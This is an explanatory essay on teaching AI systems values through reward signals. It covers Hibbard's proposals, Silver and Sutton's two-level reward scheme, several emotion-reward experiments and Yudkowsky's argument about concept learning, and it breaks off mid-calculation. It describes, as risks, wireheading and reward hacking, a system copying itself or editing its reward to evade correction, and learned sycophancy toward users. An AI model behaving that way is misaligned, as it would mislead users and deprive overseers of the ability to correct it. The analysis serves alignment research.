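# Teaching Values to AI with Artificial Pleasure Signals, and What the Learned Value Tracks

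## How does a pleasure signal teach a machine?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system with a number called a reward signal. The system receives the number after it acts, and a learning rule strengthens whatever led to high numbers and weakens whatever led to low ones. The number plays roughly the role that pleasure and pain play in an animal, so it can also be called a pleasure signal, though "pleasure" here refers to that role and doesn't imply any feeling. Programs have learned to play chess and video games this way. A more ambitious proposal is to use the same method to give an AI good values. The designers show it many situations, send a positive number in the good ones, and expect the system to come to value what the good ones have in common.

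Suppose a machine with a camera and a microphone sits in a family's kitchen. Software reads the faces and voices in the room and sends the machine +1 when people seem happy, −1 when they seem miserable and 0 otherwise. At first the machine acts more or less at random. After some months it plays music when the daughter comes home in a bad mood, keeps quiet at breakfast, and reminds the father of his mother's birthday. Its designers wanted it to care whether people are happy, even in a house it had never seen, and not just to be good at earning +1s. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed a plan of this kind for machines far more capable than people. Whether the plan would work depends on what the signal changes inside the machine.

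### Reward, policy, value function and world model

The simplest thing the number can change is the policy, the rule by which the machine chooses what to do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. At seven in the morning, with two silent people at the table, the kitchen machine's policy might give "stay quiet" a probability of 0.9 and "play music" 0.1. If the machine plays music and the people dislike it, the 0.1 shrinks. A machine could have only a policy, and it would then resemble a large collection of reflexes.

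Many systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward a situation will bring from now on. This estimate is useful because reward tends to arrive long after the action that earned it. Reward and value often differ. If the machine wakes the father from a nap because his train leaves in twenty minutes, it gets a scowl and a −1, but the resulting situation may still have a high value, because missing the train would have meant a miserable evening.

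A world model is the machine's learned picture of how things are and what follows from what. It includes facts, such as that loud music wakes the baby, but not judgments about whether waking the baby is bad. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI modeled on the brain, distinguishes learning facts from learning desires. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala updates a person's world model without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant gives them a new desire.

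### The temporal-difference update

A standard rule for learning the value function is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The present situation is s, and the next one is s′. V(s) is the machine's current estimate of the reward still to come from s, and the arrow means "replace the old estimate with the new one". The reward received between s and s′ is r. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

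The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between two estimates of the same quantity. V(s) is the machine's estimate on arriving in state s. One step later, the machine has received the reward r and reached state s′, so r + γV(s′) is based on more information. The rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. In many systems the same error also adjusts the policy, making an action more probable if it turns out better than predicted.

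Suppose that whenever the grandmother's car pulls into the drive, the daughter laughs and the machine receives a reward of 1. The episode ends there, so V(s′) is 0. The car's value V starts at 0, and α is 0.5.

- After the first visit, V = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.
- After the second, V = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.
- After the third, V = 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875.

Each visit halves the distance between the value and 1, so after ten visits the value is about 0.999. The prediction error also halves each time (1, then 0.5, then 0.25), and the machine learns nothing from a reward it fully expects. But if the daughter stopped laughing after the third visit, the reward on the fourth would be 0 and the value of the car would drop from 0.875 to 0.4375.

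Value also spreads to earlier events. Suppose the grandmother always telephones before she sets out, and no reward comes between the call and the car. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the call gains no value on the first visit, because the car was still worth 0 when it appeared. On the second visit the car is worth 0.5, so the call's value rises halfway from 0 to 0.5, reaching 0.25. On the third visit it reaches 0.5. The call now has a positive value even though no reward has ever directly followed it.

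Something similar seems to happen in animals. Dopamine neurons in monkeys at first respond to an unexpected drop of juice. After training, they respond instead to a light that comes before the juice, and if the juice doesn't follow, their firing falls below its normal level. This pattern matches a prediction error, which is one reason to doubt that dopamine is a simple measure of pleasure.

The update contains r and s, the situation as the machine represents it, but no term for the daughter's happiness. In a small problem, the machine can keep a table with one value for each situation. A realistic machine meets too many situations for a table, so a neural network computes V from features of the scene. Adjusting the network for one car in one drive therefore also changes the value of every scene with similar features. A table has no learned value for a situation the machine has never visited,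 but a network outputs a value for any situation, including those in which the machine has never received a reward.

### How a planner uses what it has learned

So far the machine only reacts. A planner lets it evaluate options in advance by combining the value function with the world model. If rain cancels the family's picnic, for example, the machine might compare laying the food out on the living-room carpet, putting on a film, and doing nothing. The world model predicts what would follow from each option, and the value function scores each prediction, giving 0.7 for the carpet, 0.4 for the film, and −0.2 for doing nothing. The machine then proposes the carpet picnic because it scored highest.

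The score a plan or idea receives at this stage is its valence, which is how good or bad the system rates it. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the process as a loop. One part of the system proposes a thought, learned assessors estimate how well it would turn out, and the system uses that estimate to either drop the thought or keep it and build on it. Thoughts consist of concepts from the world model, so what the machine pursues depends on which concepts gained positive valence during training.

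A planner can therefore change its behaviour without any change in what it values. If the kitchen machine learns that the grandmother is back from holiday, it may suggest ringing her that afternoon. It needed no reward to learn that fact, which gave it a new way to satisfy the values it already had. This is useful if those are the values the designers intended.

### Reward, value and felt pleasure

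The word "pleasure" makes it easy to confuse the reward the programmers write, the value the system learns, and the feeling of pleasure.

The designers chose the procedure that produces the reward. In the kitchen, it is the face-reading software and the rule that turns its output into +1, 0 or −1. The learned value is stored in the adjusted connections of the machine's network. Nobody wrote it, and nobody can infer it from the reward procedure alone, because it also depends on what the machine experienced and how its network generalises.

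The designers' intention can get lost in two places. First, the reward may not match what they meant, as when the software takes a polite smile for happiness. Byrnes calls a good match here outer alignment. Second, even if the software reads faces perfectly, the machine could still learn to value visiting cars. Byrnes uses inner alignment to mean a match between the reward and the learned value function, so that a plan scores well when it would bring reward. A machine needs both to end up with the motivation its designers intended, and he holds that neither comes about automatically.

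Whether any of this involves feeling is disputed. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that the reward function defines an agent's satisfaction and that a simple agent differs from a human brain in degree, not in kind. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, looks at three recent attempts to find states in language models that play the part of pleasantness and unpleasantness. He concludes that the experiments do not adequately separate such states from preferences, value judgments or role-play. (Philosophers also call felt pleasantness "valence". Here the word means only the score a thought receives.)

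The proposals to teach values by reward need only the reward and the learned value. The update above is calculated the same way whether or not the machine feels pleasure.

### Why the test comes outside training

The situations a system encounters while it learns form its training distribution. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike those, not merely new. If a cousin the machine has never encountered joins the family for breakfast, the situation is still in distribution because it resembles the breakfasts in the machine's training. A funeral reception in the same kitchen is out of distribution because people are sad and would not want to be cheered up.

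Good behaviour inside the training distribution says little about what the machine values. In the kitchen, the family's happiness, their smiles and the +1 arrived together, over and over. A machine that valued any one of the three would have learned to play the same music on the same afternoons. Byrnes gives the example of a system that receives negative reward for lying. If its trainers catch every lie, an aversion to lying and an aversion to getting caught fit the record equally well, and the two part company only once there is a lie that nobody would catch. So the test of a value is a case in which things that used to go together separate, and by construction the training record contains no such case. (If it did, the reward in that case would already have favoured one reading over the other.)

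Leike and colleagues list poor performance outside the training distribution among the known weaknesses of machine learning, though they do not think it rules out learning what users intend. Planning makes this weakness more pressing because a planner can leave its training distribution just by putting together ideas that nobody has tried, while a system that only reacts leaves it when the world around it changes. In Byrnes's description, the planner's value function then has to score a thought it has no data on, and does so by matching parts of that thought to old ones that earned or lost reward.

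### Four candidates for what a learned value tracks

The kitchen machine may have learned to value the intended concept, the well-being of the people around it. If so, it would leave the mourners alone and care about someone whose face it could not see.

The machine may have learned a proxy, a feature that accompanied the intended concept in training but can occur without it elsewhere. Smiling faces are the obvious example here, but laughter, a tidy kitchen or the grandmother's car would also qualify. The machine would pursue its proxy as competently as it would have pursued the intended concept.

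The machine may instead value the signal itself, or whatever directly causes the signal, such as the output of the face-reading software. People and their smiles would then matter to it as a means of getting the +1. Acting directly on the signal, rather than on what it was supposed to measure, is called wireheading.

The remaining possibility is that the machine doesn't value any single thing. Training may have left it with a set of dispositions tied to particular situations, such as keeping quiet at breakfast, playing music when someone is in a bad mood, and giving reminders before birthdays. An observer could describe these dispositions as concern for the family, and that description would predict the machine's behavior well enough in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, there might be no fact about what the machine wants beyond which dispositions the situation triggers.

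Four scenes show where the candidates agree and differ. The entries are the values that each kind of machine would assign to each scene.

| Scene | Intended concept | Proxy (smiling faces) | The signal | Bundle of dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family is happy and smiling, as in training | High | High | High | High |
| The family is happy behind carnival masks, and the software registers nothing | High | Low | Low | Depends on which dispositions the scene sets off |
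| The family smiles for a photograph in the middle of a bitter quarrel | Low | High | High | Depends on which dispositions the scene sets off |
| The kitchen is empty and a fault sends +1 every second | Low | Low | High | Probably nothing, if every disposition needs people present |

Forecasters have drawn up similar lists. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists what Agent-3, an imagined future system, might end up pursuing, including the goals its developers intended, a partly wrong version of them, reward or reinforcement itself, and proxies that correlate with reward. The word "goals" fits the bundle less well. In the discussion of *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses posted on the forum LessWrong, the author wondered whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" might have been a better word.

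The learned value can also track several of these candidates at once. A value function adds up contributions from many features, and the temporal-difference update doesn't restrict it to one. The kitchen machine might give most of its weight to how people are faring, some to smiles and a little to the signal. It would seem to care about people until it came across a plan that scored very high on smiles and badly on everything else.

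## Who has proposed to instil values this way, and with which signals?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made his proposal in a 2001 magazine column that normally covered data visualization. He started from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm humans. Hibbard thought that any such laws would be ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine might interpret them as a clever lawyer would, so he preferred to shape the machine's motives.

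Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this recogniser into much more capable machines and use its output as the reward signal. In the kitchen example, the face-reading software is the recogniser. Hibbard called this an innate emotion, specifically love for all humans. He also wanted the capable machines to learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as rewards too.

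Hard-wiring the recogniser protects it from tampering by the machine that learns from it, but also preserves any errors it had when it was installed.

### Safeguards against a bad total

Hibbard saw from the start that a single number for everyone's happiness could go wrong. Suppose three people score 8, 6 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, for an average of 5. If the third person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 7, and a machine that learns from the average is rewarded for the death. In 2001 he responded by comparing the machine to a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed.

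Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard suggested that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score. The death in the example then lowers the average from 5 to about 4.7. He also wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness, so that lifting someone from 1 to 2 earns more than lifting someone from 8 to 9, but he left the exact weights to politics.

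By 2006 Hibbard was willing to accept averaging again. In *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), an email exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which studied the risks of advanced AI, he listed conditions for a fair test of his ideas. One was that the machine should gain nothing just by increasing or reducing the number of people. Averaging meets that condition better than summing, provided the dead are still counted.

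Other safeguards concern the machine's own interests. A machine that enjoyed human company might force itself on people, so Hibbard proposed to reward it when people want to be with it. Otherwise, he wanted it to have no values in its own interest. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), he conceded that it would develop some anyway. For example, it would want more accurate predictions because they help it make people happy. He judged such interests safe because they stay subordinate to human ones. His later papers are more careful, and allow the machine more computing power only when it predicts that the increase would produce a net gain in happiness.

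All of this is about how the machine uses the happiness scores it has, so a better way of combining them won't correct a recogniser that misreads faces.

### From a fixed recogniser to human agreement

The 2004 paper changed how the machine gets its scores. Hibbard now proposed two sets of learning processes running side by side:

1. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises.
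2. The other set learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as the first set currently defines it.

In the kitchen, the machine might classify the grandmother's silence at dinner as contentment. If she says she is bored and the others agree, then without any reprogramming, the first set of processes changes its classification and the second set no longer gets a reward for leaving her to sit in silence.

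Hibbard made the change because the world won't stay the same, especially with intelligent machines in it. If people alter their bodies or how they express themselves, a recogniser from an earlier decade will misread them. Hibbard explicitly rejected the hard-wired version in the 2006 exchange.

Yudkowsky thought the revision made no important difference, because the machine still learns from something it observes, now people saying yes instead of smiles. He imagined molecular speakers chirping their approval. Hibbard replied that humans agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for matching their classifications would learn to do so. They disagreed about whether intelligence and a reward for agreement are enough to determine a classification, including for objects that people never had a chance to judge.

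The scheme is also circular, because it counts agreement only from those the machine already recognises as people. If the machine wrongly leaves someone out, that person's protest doesn't count as a correction, and someone else has to object on their behalf.

### Lasting satisfaction and a learner that looks ahead

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, next revised what the scores should stand for, replacing immediate pleasure with expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He cited the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who chase pleasure tend not to find happiness, while people with a purpose outside their own pleasure do. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, proposed that anyone or anything with far more than normal human intelligence be required to value the long-term life satisfaction of every other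 intelligent mind.

A machine that sees only today's facial expressions can't observe life satisfaction directly. Hibbard relied on two things from the previous section to address this. One is the discount factor γ. Suppose an indulgence brings +1 today and −0.2 on each of the next ten days. With γ at 0.5 per day, the total is about +0.8 and the machine recommends the indulgence. With γ at 0.99, the total is about −0.9 and it doesn't.

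Hibbard also relied on the machine's world model. In 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a reward for happy faces and voices could be satisfied by a euphoria drug or by enormous numbers of microscopic mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like that. An intelligent machine, he argued, would learn that human happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that misery goes with loneliness and addiction. He gave himself as an example. He loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurs to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

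This answer works better against the drug than against the doll. A planner with a long horizon can foresee the addiction and reject the drug because of it, but a doll that smiles for a thousand years has no bad morning after. To reject the doll, the machine has to exclude dolls from the things whose happiness counts. Foresight doesn't do that. Hibbard did have a separate reply, in the 2005 paper, which was that superintelligent machines will be better than we are at telling people from dolls. But being able to tell them apart is a fact in the world model, and whether the difference matters to the machine depends on what it learned to value. The example of his wife has the same weakness. Hibbard cares about her as well as about the sound, so it shows how someone with the intended value behaves, and leaves open whether the reward would have produced that value. (He acknowledged an error in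 the 2001 proposal himself in 2012.)

### Silver and Sutton's two levels

Hibbard wanted the same target for every machine, but Silver and Sutton more recently proposed letting each user set the target. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. Both are prominent reinforcement learning researchers, and Sutton published the temporal-difference method in 1988.

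Silver and Sutton object to rewards that come from expert judgment. If an expert grades health advice before anyone has followed it, the system can never discover advice that is better than the expert realises. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment after the action. For example, a person can bake a cake, eat it and report how it tasted, which is more informative than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their long list of possible signals includes exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit, hunger, and pleasure and pain.

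They accept that an agent that maximises one such number won't reliably do what users want, and so they add a second level. One of their examples is a user who tells an assistant to "improve my fitness". The scheme then runs like this:

1. A neural network takes the assistant's interactions with the user and the environment as input, and outputs a single number, the reward. For this request the number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.
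2. The assistant learns by trial and error to raise that number. This is the lower level, and most of the learning happens here without human help.
3. Now and then the user gives feedback, for instance on how satisfied they are.
4. The feedback adjusts the reward network, which may now select different measurements or combine them differently. This is the upper level.
5. The assistant goes on learning, from the adjusted reward.

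Silver and Sutton don't give a formula, but a toy example shows the purpose of the upper level. In this example, steps and sleep are each scored from 0 to 1, and the reward starts as 0.8 × steps + 0.2 × sleep. The assistant compares two plans. Midnight walks score 1.0 for steps and 0.4 for sleep, for a reward of 0.88. Lunchtime walks score 0.7 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.74. The assistant recommends midnight walks, and the user complains of exhaustion. The upper level uses the complaint to change the weights to 0.4 for steps and 0.6 for sleep. Midnight walks now earn 0.64 and lunchtime walks 0.82, so the assistant recommends lunchtime walks instead.

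The structure closely resembles Hibbard's from 2004. In both, people correct the definition of a good outcome, and a separate learner pursues the outcome as currently defined. But Hibbard wanted a machine that loves everyone, while Silver and Sutton want one that users can steer towards whatever goal they choose. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that one may also view the user's feedback as the real reward, and the fitness measurements as something the system constructs to earn more of it. On that reading, the system as a whole pursues reported satisfaction, and fitness is a means to it.

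Byrnes discusses the same example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. If a wearable tracker measures steps, the assistant could get more reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could increase sleep by drugging the user, or fitness by forcing them to exercise. He says this simplifies the proposal by leaving out the upper level. A user who finds the tracker on a paint shaker will be dissatisfied, and the reward network will change in response.

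Silver and Sutton rely on that kind of correction. They say people could modify the reward at signs of human concern, long before a paperclip-making machine used up the Earth's resources, but that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's systems this way. He expects the method to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, because some plans, such as copying itself elsewhere or editing its own reward, leave nobody able to correct it afterwards. The scheme therefore depends on the bad plans being small and visible at first. That is a reasonable bet for a fitness assistant on a phone, but it gets worse as the assistant becomes more capable.

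### Two experiments from 2018

Researchers had already tried human reactions as a training signal on a small scale. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of a cat, a crab or a rhinoceros. In a pilot with seven people, higher ratings of a sketch went with contented and amused faces, and lower ratings with frowns of concentration and sadness. The team then recorded 28 people through their webcams as they looked at 334 sketches. One network learned to predict the facial reaction from the 128 numbers, and another learned to adjust those numbers to improve the predicted reaction. This isn't strictly reinforcement learning, since no agent acts and then collects a reward, but the predicted reaction serves the same purpose as a reward.

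The method worked modestly. In a blind comparison, 79 new viewers preferred the adjusted sketches 2,843 times and the originals 1,770 times. In a separate test, 76 viewers' faces showed more amusement and less sadness in response to the adjusted sketches. The preference result matters more because it checks the facial-expression signal against people's choices.

In the same paper, Jaques and colleagues report that some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face in the webcam window, and that one smiled broadly at a drawing no better than a scribble. Average sadness rose as people looked at more sketches. The adjusted cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers, but the result doesn't show whether they were better drawings or just made people smile back. Jaques and colleagues suggested that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to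 act against human interests. Their experiment doesn't test that, because a drawing program can get smiles only by drawing.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a signal that people can't easily fake. When a person is startled or afraid, the body moves blood away from the fingers and the pulse there weakens. Four drivers wore a sensor on one finger while steering a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each. In one recording, the pulse weakened before the driver hit a wall. The signal is attractive as a reward because it can change before a crash, whereas an ordinary penalty comes only when the crash happens. A network then learned to predict pulse strength from the view through the windscreen.

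The self-driving agent received a mixture of two rewards:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, such as speed, r̃ is the predicted pulse strength, and λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. If λ is 0.5, driving at 0.8 of top speed right beside a wall, where the predicted pulse is 0.2, gives a total reward of 0.5. Driving at 0.6 of top speed in the open, where the predicted pulse is 0.9, gives 0.75. In all three tasks that McDuff and Kapoor tried, an agent with a suitable mixture learned faster than one with only the task reward or only the pulse, and the mixture also reduced collisions during learning.

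During training, the agent's "fear" signal came from a network that used camera frames to predict the physiological response in one particular driver's finger. The main results use the network for the first participant, who had found the task very stressful. The predicted signal worked well enough in the maze, because the walls and tight corners that frightened the driver could also damage the car. It would be less useful for dangers that don't look frightening. The agent also received an explicit penalty of −10 for each collision, so the fear signal was not the only thing discouraging crashes.

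### A simulated person's mood as reward

With language models, the signal no longer has to come from a human. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort simulated users. A second language model plays each user, with a given personality, background, goal for the conversation and hidden intention. After each reply, it reasons about how this person would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100. For example, if a simulated student who has failed an exam ends at 70, the reward is 0.7. The training set had 500 such scenarios.

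The model's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. What the model learned carried over only partly to everyday chit-chat, which was not part of the training. Its score there rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with 80.9 for GPT-4o.

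Wang and colleagues call these emotion rewards "verifiable". The simulator writes down its reasoning, so anyone can check how it arrived at a score, but this doesn't show whether a real person would feel better. They cite evidence that the scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which gives the scores some support. But by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing, so a habit that earns high scores only from DeepSeek-V3 would raise the test score too. *RLVER* also reports that models trained without a written reasoning step tended towards safe, generic reassurance, though the best of them still scored 68.3.

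Later work has mostly made the signal more detailed. *MICA* (2026) represents the simulated user's needs as a point in three dimensions and rewards each reply that moves the point closer to zero, where the needs are met. *EIBench* (2026) tracks how upset the simulated user is and the state of the relationship, so that a good reply earns credit even if the conversation ends badly. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a reward for empathy with one for sounding human, and says its reward system has to prevent reward hacking. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes the word "verifiable", calling empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because no reply is uniquely right. It argues that the standard for a good reply should shift during the conversation as the person's needs do.

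A more precise score doesn't help if the simulated people want the wrong thing. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) included simulated users who secretly wanted validation, and the trained model became more inclined to endorse what all users said. Among users who had come for reflection or analysis, endorsement rose from 0.71 to 0.92. The opening message gives little indication of what a user wants, and the model rarely tried challenging anyone, so the reward had few challenges to reinforce. When none of the simulated users sought validation, endorsement changed by no more than 0.03.

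One would naturally blame the emotion score, but the researchers checked. They replaced it with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that saw neither the score nor the user's profile, and most of the effect remained. That rating could still see how the users reacted. Their pleasure at being agreed with was in the transcript, and any reward that takes account of people's reactions will pick it up. (Companies that train deployed chatbots on user approval have the same difficulty with real people.)

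### The signals compared

Every signal so far stands in for something else, some much more closely than others. Byrnes has proposed setting the valence of a concept the system already has, which would avoid the need for an outside signal, so the table has no row for this plan.

| Proposal or system | Reward signal | What it measures directly | What it is meant to stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard, 2001 | Output of a fixed happiness recogniser | Faces, voices and body language | People's happiness |
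| Hibbard, 2004 | Output of a recogniser that keeps learning from human agreement | The same cues, sorted the way people say they should be | Happiness as people themselves classify it |
| Hibbard, 2008 | The same, with heavy weight on the distant future | Present expressions and predictions of later ones | Long-term life satisfaction |
| Silver and Sutton, lower level | A combination of heart rate, sleep and steps | Readings from a wearable device | The user's fitness |
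| Silver and Sutton, upper level | User feedback | What the user reports | What the user wanted from the request |
| Jaques and colleagues | Predicted facial reaction | Expression scores from webcam images of earlier viewers | How much people like a sketch |
| McDuff and Kapoor | Predicted pulse strength | Camera frames, matched to a driver's earlier pulse | Safety from a crash |
| Wang and colleagues | Final emotion score of a simulated user | A language model's estimate of an imaginary person's mood | Whether a reply would comfort a real person |

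## Do the training cases settle which concept is learned?

Suppose the designers found a perfect signal, so that the kitchen machine received +1 exactly when the family was doing well. They could still show it only a limited number of cases, and the machine would have to work out what those cases had in common. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that the cases alone can't settle which concept the machine learns. The essay is about Hibbard's 2001 plan, but the argument applies to any attempt to teach a value by example.

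Any finite set of labelled cases fits many concepts. The one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some generalisations over others. It may not be the right one, which depends on what the designers care about. The labels are evidence of what the designers care about only where it affected how they labelled the cases they happened to choose.

### How many concepts fit?

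A concept, in this argument, is a rule that sorts every possible case into positive or negative. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* gives the example of a learner who has to find out which days are good for tennis. Days differ in sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), temperature (warm or cold), humidity (normal or high) and wind (strong or weak), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day. A concept classes each kind as positive (good for tennis) or negative, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible concepts.

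Each new label rules out half of the remaining concepts. After labels for 23 of the 24 kinds of day, two concepts remain, and they give opposite answers about the last kind. A learner that started by treating all the concepts as equally likely can therefore only guess about that day.

Such a learner could manage with far fewer labels by considering fewer concepts. If it allows only rules that fix some attributes and ignore the rest, such as "warm days" or "sunny days with weak wind", it has 109 to choose from. If each label rules out about half of the remaining rules, seven labels are enough. But it can never learn "sunny or warm", because no rule of this form expresses it.

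*Magical Categories* repeats the count for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Such an image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. There are 2^(2^65,536) concepts that sort those images into positive and negative.

The number of those concepts overstates the problem, because nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of images that no practical learner would consider. The count proves that a learner needs some bias, but not that its bias will differ from ours, and people and machines both generalise well from a few examples in many ordinary tasks. The main difficulty is that several fairly simple concepts fit the cases, such as "a smile" and "a person who is happy".

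### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

Yudkowsky makes the same point with two lists. The first contains the training cases, with three smiles labelled positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. The second contains things the system encounters after becoming superintelligent, including galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces made of molecules.

| Item | Label in training | What the designers want | A rival concept |
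|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | + | + | + |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | − | − | − |
| A new human smile | None | + | + |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, tiny factories | None | − | − |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | − | + |

The two right-hand columns match for every labeled case. They differ only for the molecular smiley faces, which nobody could have shown the system during training because they didn't exist yet.

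He had used an earlier version of the lists in his 2006 emails to Hibbard. In that version the negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car, so "a human face" would have fitted the labels as well as "a smile" did. The 2008 version rules out that reading by including frowns as negative examples. Labels can therefore rule out a rival concept, provided somebody has thought of it and included a case that it would misclassify.

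*Magical Categories* also retells a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly classifies all of another 100 photographs kept back for testing. But when the Pentagon tries it on other photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the empty forests from sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny days.

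The story is unverified. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never tracked down an original source and that it "might or might not be fact". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that traces the story back to 1992 and examines two related anecdotes from the 1960s, concludes that it probably never happened. Versions disagree about whether the network relied on clouds, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in film development. The story may have started with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. A similar story, in which a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, has a real source, but those researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

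So the tank example is not evidence, but it does illustrate that testing on held-back cases won't reveal that the wrong concept was learned if those cases share the same accidental pattern.

### Can a superintelligence mistake a smiley face for a person?

Yudkowsky introduced the example of molecular smiley faces in a draft book chapter on the risks of AI, which he circulated in June 2006. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class, and whether a superintelligence hard-wired to that network would end up covering the galaxy with such pictures.

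In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it requires a system intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn the difference. In his emails, he also complained that Yudkowsky was judging reinforcement learning in general by the failings of one primitive algorithm that Hibbard had never proposed using.

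Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart but denied that this would help. A program can tell two images apart by comparing their pixels, but deciding which one counts as a positive case takes information that neither image contains. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story, so that the army wanted a detector of cloudy days, used the same photographs and labels, and ended up with a network that detected tanks. The programmers would have thought the network stupid for missing the weather. In both versions, calling the network stupid just means that it didn't learn what the programmers had in mind.

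A molecular smiley face is unlike the smiles in the training set, but so is the smile of someone with a badly burned face, and we want that smile to count. A system therefore can't determine whether something is good just by detecting that it is unusual.

Hibbard had written that the system would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human. When Yudkowsky suggested "classify in the same way humans do", Hibbard accepted that as the better wording, but he still expected a reward for human agreement to teach the system to do this. Yudkowsky had raised a problem with timing in his reply to an earlier message from Hibbard. Early on, the system can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it about them. By the time it can, people's frowns count for very little against the enormous number of smiley faces it is producing.

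Hibbard's reply shows that perception needn't be the obstacle. A system must be able to represent the difference between people and pictures before it can learn to value only one of them, and a very capable system would represent it. His recogniser was also meant to use voices and body language, and each extra cue rules out some rival concepts. Voices, for example, rule out smiley faces but not talking dolls. But neither this reply nor his earlier one about dolls settles whether the system would value people or pictures of them.

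Yudkowsky's argument shows that the labels don't guarantee that the system will learn the designers' concept. By the same reasoning, they don't guarantee that it will learn the smiley-face concept either. Predicting a galaxy full of smiley faces would require knowing something about the system's inductive bias, and neither man had measurements of it. From the two lists alone, I would conclude that the bad outcome is possible, but I couldn't estimate how likely it is.

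Learning the concept better wouldn't prevent every failure. Even if the system learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile, and didn't count molecule-sized smiley faces, Yudkowsky expected it to behave well only while it was weak and had to please people to get smiles. Once it was strong, he expected it to start fixing people's faces into permanent smiles. The designers' mistake in that case would be training it on smiles when they cared about happiness.

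### What one separating case is worth

A small calculation shows why many cases can teach so little. Suppose the kitchen machine's learning rule assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to the concept "a smile-shaped pattern", because it is simpler, and 0.3 to the concept "the smile of a person who is well". Suppose also that 5% of the labels are wrong, whichever concept is right.

The machine now goes through a thousand ordinary scenes in which the people who smile are well. Both concepts predict the same label every time, and each gives the predicted label a probability of 0.95 and a mistaken label 0.05. After each scene, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both concepts by the same number, so the odds stay at 7 to 3.

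The concepts differ on the next scene, in which the family smiles for a photograph during a bitter quarrel. A person who knows about the quarrel labels the scene negative.

- "A smile-shaped pattern" gave that label a probability of 0.05, and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035.
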